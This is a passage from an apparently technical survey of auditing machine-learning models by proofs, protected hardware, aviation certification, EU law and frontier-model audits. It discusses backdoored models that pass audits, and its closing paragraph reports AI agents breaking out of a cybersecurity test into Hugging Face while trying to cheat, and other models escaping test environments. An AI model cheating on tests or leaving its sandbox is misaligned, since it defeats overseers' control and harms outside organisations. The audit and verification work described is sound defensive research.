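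Anchuri and colleagues have the checker verify even less. The checker picks a random output neuron, confirms that its value follows from the neurons that feed into it, moves to one of those at random, and continues back to the input. This cuts the time to produce a proof from minutes to milliseconds. Their security argument covers a company that substitutes a model with substantially different behaviour. It might not cover an X-ray model with one rare, deliberate fault, because that model might be too similar to the certified one. The protocol also reveals some of the model's internal values.

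### Retraining to challenge a claim

Proving a training run remains far slower than proving an output. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) cite a system that took 22 minutes to prove one training step on 16 images for VGG-11, a mid-sized image classifier. They propose replacing the proof with a check made only when a client suspects the trainer. The client then asks an auditor to repeat the training with the same data, settings and random numbers.

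Both parties save the weights at regular intervals and hash them. They then hash the hashes in pairs until a single value, the root, represents the whole run. If the two roots match, the claim holds. If they differ, the parties compare the hashes one level down, follow the branch that differs, and repeat. With 1,024 saved versions, ten comparisons lead to the first version that differs. A judge then has to rerun only the short stretch of training before that version to see who is wrong, so an auditor also can't win with a false accusation.

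The difficulty is rounding, which gives honest parties with different graphics processors slightly different weights. Srivastava and colleagues calculate with extra digits and round after each operation, which removes most of the differences. But if the trainer gets 2.499 and the auditor 2.501, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 for one and 3 for the other. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded values near the halfway point, and the auditor rounds the same way. The trainer records nothing for values close to a whole number, because copying the direction could create a mismatch. A trainer with 1.999 rounds up to 2, but an auditor with 2.001 who also rounded up would get 3.

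With this method, three types of Nvidia processor produced identical weights for ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million parameters, and for GPT-2. An earlier scheme, proof of learning, accepted approximate matches between weights, and other researchers found ways to forge training runs within the tolerance. In 2023, Choi and colleagues proposed a different check, which relies on a model temporarily overfitting its training data. It resists several of the known forgeries, but Srivastava and colleagues object that this overfitting may not always occur.

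Retraining takes as much computation as the original run, and the auditor has to see all the training data. Retraining would suit a hospital that hired a company to train a model on the hospital's own X-rays. A company that wants to keep its data secret would need a different method.

### Certifying a finished model without its training data

It may be enough to prove something about the finished model instead of every training step. In *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026) look for a number that predicts how well a model will do on new data. They build on sharpness, which measures how much the error on the training data rises when the weights change slightly. Models with low sharpness tend to do better on new data.

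The directional sharpness measure applies a short series of small changes to the weights, each based on a few random training examples, and records the sharpness s and the training loss L at every step. Its value is the standard deviation of ln(s²/L) over the steps. If s²/L stays at 2, the value is 0. If it alternates between 1 and 100 over ten steps, the value is about 2.3, a sign that the model is unstable.

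Across 1,152 image classifiers, directional sharpness had a rank correlation of up to 0.90 with the gap between test and training loss, while the older measures reached at most 0.64. It also exposed a classifier with a backdoor, whose value was about 16 times that of a normal classifier with the same accuracy on clean images.

Tan and colleagues estimate that a zero-knowledge proof of this number would take 89 minutes for VGG-11, compared with 118,671 hours, or more than 13 years, for a proof of the full training run. They extrapolated both figures from an earlier system. The training data stays hidden, but the party checking the proof has the model, so the method suits a company that sells its weights but keeps its X-rays private. The method assumes that someone has authenticated the data, and it proves only that the company computed the number correctly. The number correlates with performance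 on new patients, so a low value is evidence of quality but doesn't guarantee it.

Bell, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization*, certify differential privacy, which has an exact definition. They first prove that an auditor cannot verify it by submitting datasets to a training service and examining the returned models. The service could drop the privacy protection whenever it finds a secret digital signature in the data. An auditor without the signing key could not trigger this, so the service would pass every test.

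Bell and colleagues have the trainer prove far fewer facts about the calculation than a full proof of training requires. Their method applies to convex problems, in which any local minimum of the error is also a global minimum. Finding the best weights may take many passes through the data, but one pass is enough to confirm that given weights are close to the best, by checking that the slope of the error there is nearly zero. Their algorithm solves a series of such problems on half of the data, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on, adding random noise to the weights each time. Together, the checks take one pass through the data, however long the search took.

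This took three hours on a laptop for a problem the size of MNIST, compared with about 100 hours for the previous method. If a trusted source supplies the random numbers, the protocol can produce a record that the public can check, but the program Bell and colleagues tested doesn't have this feature. The method also doesn't extend to neural networks, because their training problems are not convex.

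### Fresh data after the commitment

Luck and colleagues found that a model can pass a cryptographically valid audit and still behave badly in use. They also prove that three steps, taken in order, prevent this: the company commits to its model, the auditor draws new examples at random from the relevant population, and the company proves the result on those examples. The audit data must be independent of both the model and the training data, which rules out public benchmarks and private test sets that the company has already seen.

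They calculate what such an audit guarantees. Suppose the auditor wants an error rate of at most t, draws n examples, and passes the model if its error on them is at most t + δ. If the model passes, its true error rate is at most t + 2δ, and the chance that an audit lets through a worse model is at most

2e^(−2nδ²).

With t = 5%, δ = 2% and 10,000 X-rays, the auditor accepts up to 7% errors in the sample and can conclude that the model's true error rate is at most 9%. The chance of passing a model with a higher rate is below 0.1%.

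The same calculation works for verified error, since each X-ray either has a robustness proof or doesn't. At 328 seconds each, 10,000 proofs would take one machine 38 days. The company has to see the X-rays, unlike in SecureCROWN. This raises the question of patient consent and means the auditor needs a new set for the next audit.

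## Audits run inside protected hardware

A zero-knowledge proof about a model can take minutes per X-ray, and the company has to see the X-rays. Protected hardware avoids both problems. The company and the auditor each send their secrets to a processor that neither can look into, and it runs an ordinary program on them at close to normal speed. But both have to trust the processor's manufacturer.

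### Enclaves and attestations

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a part of a computer that nothing outside it can read or alter, not even the operating system or the machine's owner. The processor encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, using a key that it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops. Early enclaves, such as Intel's SGX, protected a single program. Newer ones, such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine, and some recent graphics processors can work inside the protected area too.

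A distant hospital needs an attestation to tell whether it is talking to an enclave and which program is running there. An attestation is a statement, signed by the hardware, of which software it has loaded. According to *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, the chip derives a signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key. As the enclave starts, the hardware computes a hash, called a measurement, of each layer of software and signs the results.

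To check an attestation, the hospital sends a random number that the signed report must include, so that nobody can reuse an old report. It then checks the manufacturer's signature and compares the measurements with the ones it expects. If the source code is public and always compiles to an identical file, anyone can rebuild the program and compute the expected measurement. The report also contains a public key that the enclave has just created. The hospital can encrypt its data with this key, and only that enclave can decrypt it.

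### The steps of an attestable audit

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses these parts to audit language models. The auditor and a regulator first agree on the audit code and the test data. The audit then goes through three enclaves, each of which starts by publishing an attestation with a fresh public key.

1. The company sends its encrypted model to the first enclave, which makes a smaller version by storing each weight with fewer digits. This is called quantization. The enclave signs the hashes of both versions. The company can skip this step if the original model fits into the enclave used for the audit.
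2. The company sends the model to the second enclave, and the auditor sends the audit code and data. The enclave runs the audit in a sandbox, which keeps the submitted code away from the enclave's own software, and produces a single overall result. It publishes the result in a public log, with an attestation that ties it to the hashes of the model and the audit.
3. The third enclave serves the model. It downloads the earlier attestations, computes the hash of the model the company has loaded, and shuts down if the hash doesn't match. A user sends an encrypted question and gets back the answer, with an attestation that links the model, the question, the answer and the audit result.

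The last step prevents a company from passing the audit with one model and selling another, a swap that SecureCROWN could not detect. In the printed listing of the second step, however, the signed data contain the hashes of the model and the audit but not the result, so someone could attach a different score to a genuine attestation. The paper's main text makes clear that the attestation should cover the result, so an implementation has to add it to the signed data.

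### Security goals and adversaries

Schnabl and colleagues set six goals.

| Goal | How the design meets it |
|---|---|
| Model verifiability | The attestation includes a hash of the model |
| Audit verifiability | It also includes a hash of the approved audit code and data |
| Confidentiality | Only the enclave can decrypt the weights and the test data |
| Transparency | The enclave's software, build instructions and attestations are public |
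| Statelessness | Each user session gets a fresh enclave with empty memory and no permanent storage |
| Output verifiability | A signature ties each answer to the audited model |

The threat model includes two adversaries. One controls the network and can intercept, change or fake messages. The other controls the machine and can copy its memory, return it to an earlier state, or look for side channels, which are indirect clues such as how long a calculation takes. The design does not prevent users from gradually extracting the model through their questions.

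It also leaves out denial of service, in which someone blocks the audit. This could matter if the company hosts the enclave, because the host can always switch it off. A company that learned of a poor result early enough could stop its publication and try again. The auditor could prevent this by recording the start of every run and counting unfinished runs as failures.

The company has to run audit code it has never seen. The sandbox gives the company some protection, as does the single overall result, which can reveal little about billions of weights. Trask and colleagues let either party hide parts of its code, as long as those parts call only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

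### The prototype and its cost

Schnabl and colleagues built their prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no graphics processor. They audited Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model with 8 billion parameters, quantized to 4 bits per weight. The model answered 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions), XSum (summaries of news articles) and ToxicChat (messages that may provoke a toxic answer). The graphics processor in the last column ran the model at 16 bits per weight.

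| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | Graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers, MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity to reference summaries, XSum | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic answers, ToxicChat | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave reduced the speed by only 10%, but it more than doubled the cost because it needed a larger machine. Most of the remaining difference in cost from a graphics processor comes from running a language model without one. The paper gives the total cost as 21.7 times that of a graphics processor, but the ratio calculated from its own prices is 48. The 21.7 figure is the ratio for the ordinary processor without an enclave.

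Protected graphics processors remove most of this overhead. Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured a slowdown of 1 to 3% for well-configured language models and 30 to 40% for standard software in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They work for Confidential.ai, which has a stake in the subject, but *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) also cites a slowdown of less than 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

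Trask and colleagues have since tested a commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, inside an enclave with an H100 graphics processor. The prompts came from an unused part of AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Google did not see the prompts, and the evaluators did not get the weights. The paper doesn't report the model's scores.

Schnabl and colleagues let a company serve the full model after an audit of a smaller, quantized version, which they treat as a valid approximation. The attestation proves that the quantized model came from the full one, but the audit score applies only to the quantized model. On MMLU, their scores differed by 7.5 percentage points, partly because the test settings also differed. A dishonest company might even make the models differ on purpose, since *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) shows that a network can contain a backdoor triggered by the environment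 it runs in. A hospital should therefore insist that the audit cover the exact version that diagnoses its patients.

### Laminator and model cards

An earlier design, *LAMINATOR* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024), attests to separate facts about a model instead of one audit. Many companies publish a model card, a short document listing a model's training data, intended use and test results, but readers have to take it on trust. *LAMINATOR* runs the program that measures each property inside an SGX enclave, which signs the result together with hashes of the model and data.

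A hospital can chain together separate attestations that a model came from a certain dataset and training procedure, that it reached a certain accuracy, and that it gave a particular answer to a particular input. If a medical society certifies a set of test X-rays, the hospital can confirm that the model behind a diagnosis is the one that scored well on that set. The training attestation has the same purpose as ZKAudit's proof of training but takes far less computation.

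Hashing and signing added at most 0.35% to the time for training or accuracy tests, compared with the same work in an enclave without attestation. They added between 40% and 3,955% to the time for single answers, because a signature takes about 30 milliseconds and the smallest model needs less than one millisecond to answer. Duddu and colleagues suggest attesting a software signing key once and using it to sign every answer. Their table puts the remaining overhead at 0.17 to 1.17%, but the times in the same table give 17 to 117%, so the table apparently lists ratios as percentages.

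Laminator was designed for classifiers. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to language models, whose training data are often too large for protected memory. The enclave has to read records from an ordinary disk, in random order, while the machine's owner could be changing them. It therefore hashes each record as it reads it and combines the hashes in a way that doesn't depend on the order. The overhead for common operations was below 11%.

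### What a signed score leaves open

Suppose an enclave runs the pneumonia model on the auditor's 1,000 X-rays, the model gets 930 right, and the enclave signs a score of 93%. The hospital can be confident that this model got this score on these images and that the same model is diagnosing its patients.

The model could still contain a backdoor, such as the corner mark that triggers the answer "healthy". If no test image has the mark, the score stays at 93%, and a pneumonia patient whose X-ray has it gets the wrong diagnosis even though the attestation is valid. The signature rules out a false report of the test, but running the test in protected hardware doesn't make it better at finding faults.

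Duddu and colleagues make the same distinction when they write that attestation "guarantees the computations done, not their correctness". Laminator's robustness attestation, for example, gives the model's accuracy on images altered by an attack, so it can miss the same errors as any other test that uses an attack.

A safety filter can be proven to have run and still miss much of the unsafe content it checks. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) used attestations to prove that a filter had run before an AI agent answered. The checks caught every attempt to change the filter's code, the attestation or the answer, but the filter recognised only 54% of unsafe content.

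### Running a verifier inside the enclave

The auditor could replace the benchmark with a verifier. The company would load its weights, and the auditor would load the verifier, the X-rays and ε. The enclave might then sign a statement that the model with a given hash is provably robust on 612 of 1,000 X-rays. The serving enclave would tie those 612 proofs to the model in use.

Nobody appears to have built a system that runs formal verification inside protected hardware, although the parts exist. Laminator can attest any property that a Python program can measure, and the verification library behind AuditAI is written in Python. Unlike SecureCROWN, an enclave could also run a full branch-and-bound search on convolutional networks without a special protocol for each operation.

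Protected hardware might slow an audit by more than the 1 to 3% measured for language models. Asad and Grunseid found that each instruction sent to a protected graphics processor takes about 12 microseconds longer. In their test program, protection made a step with 181 instructions take 2.41 times as long when the instructions were sent one by one, and 1.04 times as long when they were sent as a single recorded batch. Branch and bound keeps changing its next calculation, so it may be harder to batch. The length of its search also depends on the weights and the X-rays, so the machine's owner might learn something about them by timing it. SecureCROWN avoids this by using a fixed sequence of steps.

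An enclave would run a faulty verifier and sign its false proofs. The auditor could reduce this risk by choosing audit code with a proof of correctness, such as the certifier of Tobler and colleagues. For more complex networks, the company could search for a certificate on its own machines and have the enclave run only a small checker that has also been proved correct.

*Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) offers a cryptographic alternative to protected hardware. It proves CROWN's bounds in zero knowledge for weights hidden behind a cryptographic commitment. The company first runs CROWN outside the proof, including the slow search for lines that bound each activation. It then proves only that the lines are valid, which takes four simple inequalities per activation. For a network with 2.9 million parameters, a proof took five minutes to produce and ten seconds to check.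 At that rate, proofs for 1,000 X-rays would take about three and a half days on one machine. The X-ray and ε are public in this scheme, whereas an enclave could keep them secret from the company. The company would also need a proof of inference for each diagnosis to show that the audited model is the one in use.

### Trust in hardware and trust in mathematics

An attestation is only as reliable as the manufacturer that certifies the signing keys. The manufacturer also writes the chip's lowest layers of software and keeps them secret, so nobody else can rebuild them to check the measurement, but users can refuse attestations from outdated versions with known faults. A flaw in the enclave's operating system or in the audit code can also defeat the audit, even if the chip works perfectly.

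Physical access is another weakness. Schnabl and colleagues rely on memory encryption to stop an attacker who has the machine, but *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks from 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that extract secrets through a device placed between the memory modules and their slots. They work because current enclaves encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way every time. An attacker who obtained a signing key could forge an attestation for any score. The X-ray company should therefore not host the audit in its own building. A guarded data centre run by someone else would be safer.

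The Gemini test was not fully independent of the designer. Google owned the model, ran the data centre, and provided the services that signed and checked the attestation. Some of the model's code was also closed to inspection, and outsiders could not build an exact copy of the enclave's operating system. Trask and colleagues disclose all of this, and the evaluators accepted the closed code.

A zero-knowledge proof relies on certain mathematical problems being too hard to solve, and in some systems on an honest setup, but it doesn't require trust in any machine. Any cryptographer can test those assumptions, whereas the secrecy of a chip's key depends on how one company made the chip and who has had access to it. Enclaves require trust in the hardware in addition to cryptographic assumptions for their hashes, signatures and encryption.

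The parties can depend less on a single manufacturer by repeating the audit on hardware from several. As Schnabl and colleagues point out, each user can then choose which attestation to believe, but every enclave holds the weights and test data, so a break in any one exposes both.

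## Certifying neural networks in aircraft and other regulated products

The audits described so far depend on an agreement between the company, the auditor and perhaps a hospital. An aircraft manufacturer, by contrast, cannot legally put a new system into service until an aviation authority approves it. In the European Union, that authority is usually the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). The law thus requires the separation between designer and auditor, but the two divide the work differently than in AuditAI.

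### Applicant and authority

The manufacturer, known in aviation law as the applicant, builds the system and supplies the evidence that it is safe. The authority reviews this evidence and decides whether it is enough. In its guidance on machine learning, EASA sets objectives for applicants and, where it can, suggests ways to meet them, called "means of compliance". If the objective is that a network be robust in the conditions it will meet in service, either a formal proof or a large set of tests could be a means of compliance.

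In AuditAI, the auditor writes the specification and runs the verifier. In certification, an applicant that wants to rely on a proof would normally do both, turning a general objective into a set of inputs and a formula, then running a verifier on its own network. The authority must then judge whether the formula captures the objective. For example, a proof that the output is stable when a sensor is off by 1% is of little use if such sensors drift by 5% in service.

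The authority also has to decide whether to trust the applicant's verifier. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, proposes a rule for AI-based tools that aviation companies use in safety-related work. A tool may need no approval if someone fully and independently checks its output, but if people rely on the output unchecked, the company has to show that the tool is trustworthy. The same rule would make sense for verifiers. An applicant who submits only a result of "proved" would have to justify trusting the program that produced it, whereas one who submits a proof certificate could let the authority check the proof with a small program.

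EASA advises authorities to decide early what documents, audit access and test evidence they need, and what may require independent assessment. An authority could therefore ask to repeat a proof itself, but it would need access to the network's weights, as well as staff who understand verification software.

### Proofs about a bearing-life estimator

EASA and Collins Aerospace, a maker of aircraft equipment, explored this use of proofs in an April 2023 report, *Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance* (ForMuLA). Learning assurance is EASA's term for the part of the evidence that concerns the training process and the trained model.

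EASA's summary of the work, *IPC Project ForMuLA*, describes the test case as a deep-learning network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. Ground crews use the estimate to plan maintenance, so an error doesn't directly affect an aircraft in flight. *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (2023) describes a convolutional network for the same task and turns requirements such as stability and monotonicity into mathematical properties.

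The output of such a network is a number, so there is no right class to protect, and a stability property needs a tolerance instead. For a recorded input x, it can take the form

|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ δ for every x′ within ε of x.

Since f(x) is a known number, this condition splits into two linear inequalities of the form c · z + d ≤ 0. Suppose the network estimates that a bearing has 500 hours left and δ is 20 hours, so the estimate must stay between 480 and 520 hours. If the verifier computes bounds of 485 and 516 hours, it has proved stability. If the bounds are 470 and 516, the result is undecided. An applicant might reasonably set a stricter limit on overestimates, because an overestimate leaves a worn bearing in the aircraft, while an underestimate wastes part of a good bearing's life.

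Monotonicity could mean that the estimate never rises when a sign of wear, such as vibration, increases. A formal specification can easily be too weak to guarantee this. Suppose the estimate is 500 hours at vibration level 0, 400 at level 1 and 450 at level 2. A proof that compares each level only with level 0 would succeed, even though the estimate rises between levels 1 and 2. To catch that rise, the verifier has to compare every pair of levels, using two copies of the network. An authority told only that monotonicity was proved would not know which property the applicant had checked.

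The 2023 paper reduces the global properties to a representative set so that existing verifiers can process them efficiently. The proofs then cover that set, so the applicant needs statistical evidence that it represents the bearings in service. EASA's summary likewise includes both formal methods and "supporting statistical techniques" in the verification work.

The summary reports that formal methods can help assess a model's stability, robustness and compliance with intended behaviour for a set of key certification objectives. It says the methods need further development to handle larger models, and it gives no success rates and recommends no particular tool. The project shows that EASA is open to such proofs, but because the bearing estimator was a demonstration, it doesn't show that EASA has approved a product on the basis of one.

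The partners' interests differed somewhat. In slides about the project, Collins Aerospace (2023) listed the goal of having EASA validate formal methods as an anticipated means of compliance, with Collins as a technology leader in the field. An equipment maker that already has the expertise would benefit if authorities came to expect formal proofs.

### Checking every input

Some aircraft systems have so few possible inputs that an applicant can check them all. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) did this for two simplified versions of ACAS X, a new collision-avoidance system. Katz and colleagues had proved selected properties of early networks for the same family of systems. Christensen and colleagues set the stricter requirement that the network give the right advice for every input on a grid.

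ACAS X looks up the right instruction to the pilot in a table. For each situation, a planning program has already scored every possible instruction, such as a weak left turn, and the system gives the one with the highest score. The full table takes up hundreds of gigabytes. Even a heavily reduced version needs at least 4 GB, but a recent flight management computer has only 512 MB. A neural network can reproduce most of the table in much less space, with some errors.

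To remove the errors, Christensen and colleagues run the trained network on every input in the table and store the inputs it gets wrong, with the right answers, in a small lookup table. In flight, the system checks this small table first and uses the network only if it finds no entry. This combination, a safety net, matches the original table on every grid point.

| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
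|---|---|---|
| Grid for each network | 32 × 41 × 41 | 65 × 39 × 39 × 41 |
| Inputs for each network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Inputs in total | 2,151,680 | 36,481,185 |
| Network alone correct | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Entries in the lookup tables | about 7,500 | about 814,000 |
| Combined size | about 5 MB | about 234 MB |

The three inputs of the horizontal system are the distance to the other aircraft, its bearing and its relative heading. The system uses a separate network for each combination of the previous instruction and the time until the aircraft are closest. Christensen and colleagues train and test on the same data, which would invalidate an ordinary audit but is harmless here because the network never has to generalise beyond the table. Poor training doesn't make a network fail the check, but it does make the lookup table larger.

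On a workstation, the vertical system took about 46 millionths of a second to produce an answer. At that speed, running it on all 36.5 million inputs would take 28 minutes.

Images, by contrast, have too many possible versions to test them all. With 256 levels for each of three colours, an image of n pixels has 256^(3n) versions. A one-pixel image has 16.8 million, which would take 13 minutes to test at the same speed. A two-pixel image has 281 trillion, which would take more than 400 years. For a CIFAR-10 photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, the number has about 7,400 digits. Even if someone could run an X-ray classifier on every possible image, there would be no table of correct diagnoses to check its answers against.

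### Between the grid points

The safety net's guarantee applies only to points on the grid. In flight, the system replaces the actual situation with the nearest grid point. The horizontal grid has points at distances of 2,000 and 3,000 feet but none in between, and its angles are 9° apart. The system therefore treats an aircraft 2,400 feet away as if it were 2,000 feet away. The check establishes that the pilot gets the table's answer for 2,000 feet, which may not be the best advice at 2,400. The original tables reduce this problem by interpolating between entries.

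An earlier safety net, from 2021, used formal proofs to cover the space between the points. As Christensen and colleagues describe it, its developers divided the inputs into 304,000 boxes and tried to prove for each box that the network's advice was consistent with the table. They started with bound propagation and used slower solvers, including Reluplex, on the boxes it left undecided. Any box that still had no proof went into the lookup table, so an undecided result, which would count against the model in AuditAI, only took up a little memory. The proofs covered only one value of the time to closest approach and one fixed speed for each aircraft.

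The 2026 systems are also much simpler than the real ones. The horizontal version assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a grid for the full horizontal system would have about 1.2 billion inputs per network. At the speed they measured, checking one network would take about seven hours, which is still feasible. But the networks and lookup tables would be considerably larger and might no longer fit on the aircraft's computer.

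Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center relate their method to eleven of EASA's objectives. One requires limits on how much worse a model may do on new inputs than on its training data. They argue that this gap is zero for a safety net, because the check covered every input on the grid. They also consider the objective for stability over the model's whole operating domain to be met. An authority might disagree, since the real domain is continuous. The applicant would still have to show that rounding to the grid is safe and that the original table gives good advice.

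### Where the aviation rules stand

EASA's objectives are not yet binding. They come from the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in 2024. EASA describes the paper as usable but not definitive guidance, which applicants can use until formal rules exist. EASA can also refer to it when agreeing on requirements for a particular project.

In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07), which it presents as a response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that a second proposal would connect this general framework to existing aviation rules, and AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that it was expected in 2026. EASA (2026) also released a draft third issue of the concept paper and took comments until 12 August. The draft adds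 reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and operations with no human present.

None of this guidance requires formal proof. According to Christensen and colleagues, the second issue cites formal methods as a promising means of compliance for robustness. EASA's overview from September 2026 refers to "robustness testing" and does not mention proofs. An applicant can therefore offer a proof and expect EASA to consider it, but can't assume it will be sufficient.

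The aviation industry is writing its own AI standard, ARP6983 / ED-324. It is being drafted by a joint committee that SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that set technical standards for aviation, have had since 2019. The committee once aimed to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

SAE International & EUROCAE's draft *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) covers only models that learn from labelled data and stop learning before they enter service. Aviation assigns software an assurance level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. In a presentation of the draft, the committee limits the first edition to level C and below for airborne systems. The presentation describes an approach based on performance thresholds and accepted error, and does not mention formal proof.

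This limit excludes some of the systems for which a proof would be most valuable. Christensen and colleagues warn that a wrong instruction from ACAS X could lead to catastrophe, so a network in that role would probably need a level above C. Its manufacturer could not rely on the new standard and would have to agree with the authority on what evidence would be suitable.

### An international standard for formal methods

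Outside aviation, developers can use ISO/IEC 24029-2, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (August 2023), which covers the use of formal methods for this assessment. The standard is written for developers rather than outside auditors. Developers following it describe the network precisely, state the requirement mathematically, and then apply a formal method, which ends in a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result.

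The developer must also use clearly specified attributes to define the domain, meaning the inputs on which the network is supposed to work. In one example from the standard, the attributes include the size of a face in pixels and how much of it is visible. A stability question can be either closed, such as whether the output changes by less than a given threshold, or open, such as how large the stable range is. AuditAI's idea of widening a range until the proof fails answers the open kind.

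Applying the standard is voluntary unless a law or contract refers to it. A company could still include a proof produced this way in the file it submits to a regulator.

### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The AI Act will apply to the X-ray classifier as well. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. It sets no numerical limit and prescribes no method, so a company could offer formal proofs, tests or both as evidence of compliance.

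Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which is a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, only some assessments involve a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has approved for the task.

| Kind of system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Medical device or other product that already needs outside assessment | The notified body for that product |
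| Biometric system, such as remote face recognition | The provider, if it fully applies the EU's harmonised standards; otherwise a notified body |
| Credit scoring, recruitment and most other listed uses | The provider itself |
| Aircraft equipment | The aviation authority, under aviation law |

Harmonised standards are European standards that the Commission has requested and officially listed. If a provider follows them, its system is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. ISO/IEC 24029-2 does not get this status automatically, although the European committee on AI standards helped to prepare it.

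EU medical device law generally requires a notified body to assess software that helps diagnose pneumonia, so the X-ray company could not approve its model by itself. A lender could approve its own credit model, even if it had never proved that the model is monotone in income.

An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Medical device law already applies to the X-ray software.

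The notified body has less power than AuditAI assumes. It can examine the company's documents and data, ask for more evidence, and run its own tests if the company's do not satisfy it. It can get access to the trained model and its parameters only by making a reasoned request after all other reasonable means of checking have proved insufficient. A notified body that wanted to run a verifier on the weights would first have to show that it could not reach a decision without them.

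## Third-party audits of frontier models by testing and inspection

A notified body can compare the X-ray classifier's answers with those of radiologists, because the model has one task and only two possible answers. A frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, may write software, advise a patient and operate a computer. Outside evaluators examine these models mainly by giving them tasks and studying what they do. They sometimes also read internal documents, interview staff or look inside the model.

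### How evaluators work

A typical evaluation is a series of questions or scenarios (NPR, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). Capability tests measure what a model can do, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program. Behaviour tests check for unwanted conduct, such as lying or going beyond the assigned task. In red-teaming, evaluators try to make the model misbehave. Other evaluations examine the company's safety procedures.

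The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) wants to turn this practice into regular audits. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) reported its launch in January 2026, alongside a paper setting out the plan. That paper, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), proposes eight principles. Under these principles, audits should cover four kinds of risk: misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. Auditors should examine the whole company, state how much confidence their conclusions deserve, get deep but secure access, and keep their findings up to date. They should also be independent experts, use rigorous methods and report clearly.

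Brundage and colleagues insist that an audit cover the whole company, because an auditor can assess one model correctly and still misjudge the risk. The company may run a second model internally with fewer restrictions. It may give the audited model a new tool the week after the audit, or combine individually safe components into an unsafe system. It may protect its public service but leave the weights where a thief can copy them and run them without the safeguards. A formal proof about one set of weights would not prevent any of these problems.

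### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. The costs below are their own very rough estimates.

| Level | Length and cost | Main access | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; written statements from the company | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment |
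| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some access to internals; samples of training logs; decision records; interviews across departments | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All weights, training data and relevant staff; continuous monitoring | Tampered monitoring or hardware; collusion between several parties |
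| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs; hardware inspection; unannounced visits | Entirely new ways to evade checks; unknown flaws in trusted cryptography |

At AAL-1, the auditor accepts most of the company's statements without checking them. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of tests found no evidence that the model can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's tests and checks whether the company followed its release rules. The auditor also compares statistical signatures of the tested and deployed models, which serves the same purpose as the hash comparison in an attestable audit.

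In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might be ready in 2027 if heavy investment began soon. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

An audit by formal proof doesn't fit neatly on this scale. Even for a narrow specification, it needs the weights, which auditors would get in full only at AAL-3. Formal verification appears at AAL-4, where it applies to the software that records what the company did. The auditor would have a proof that this software works correctly, but would still have to judge the model's behaviour by other means.

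### METR's work at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Californian non-profit, investigated the attack with Redwood Research, another non-profit. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the agents were trying to cheat on the test, and that METR later investigated incidents in which Anthropic's models got from test environments into outside organisations' systems.

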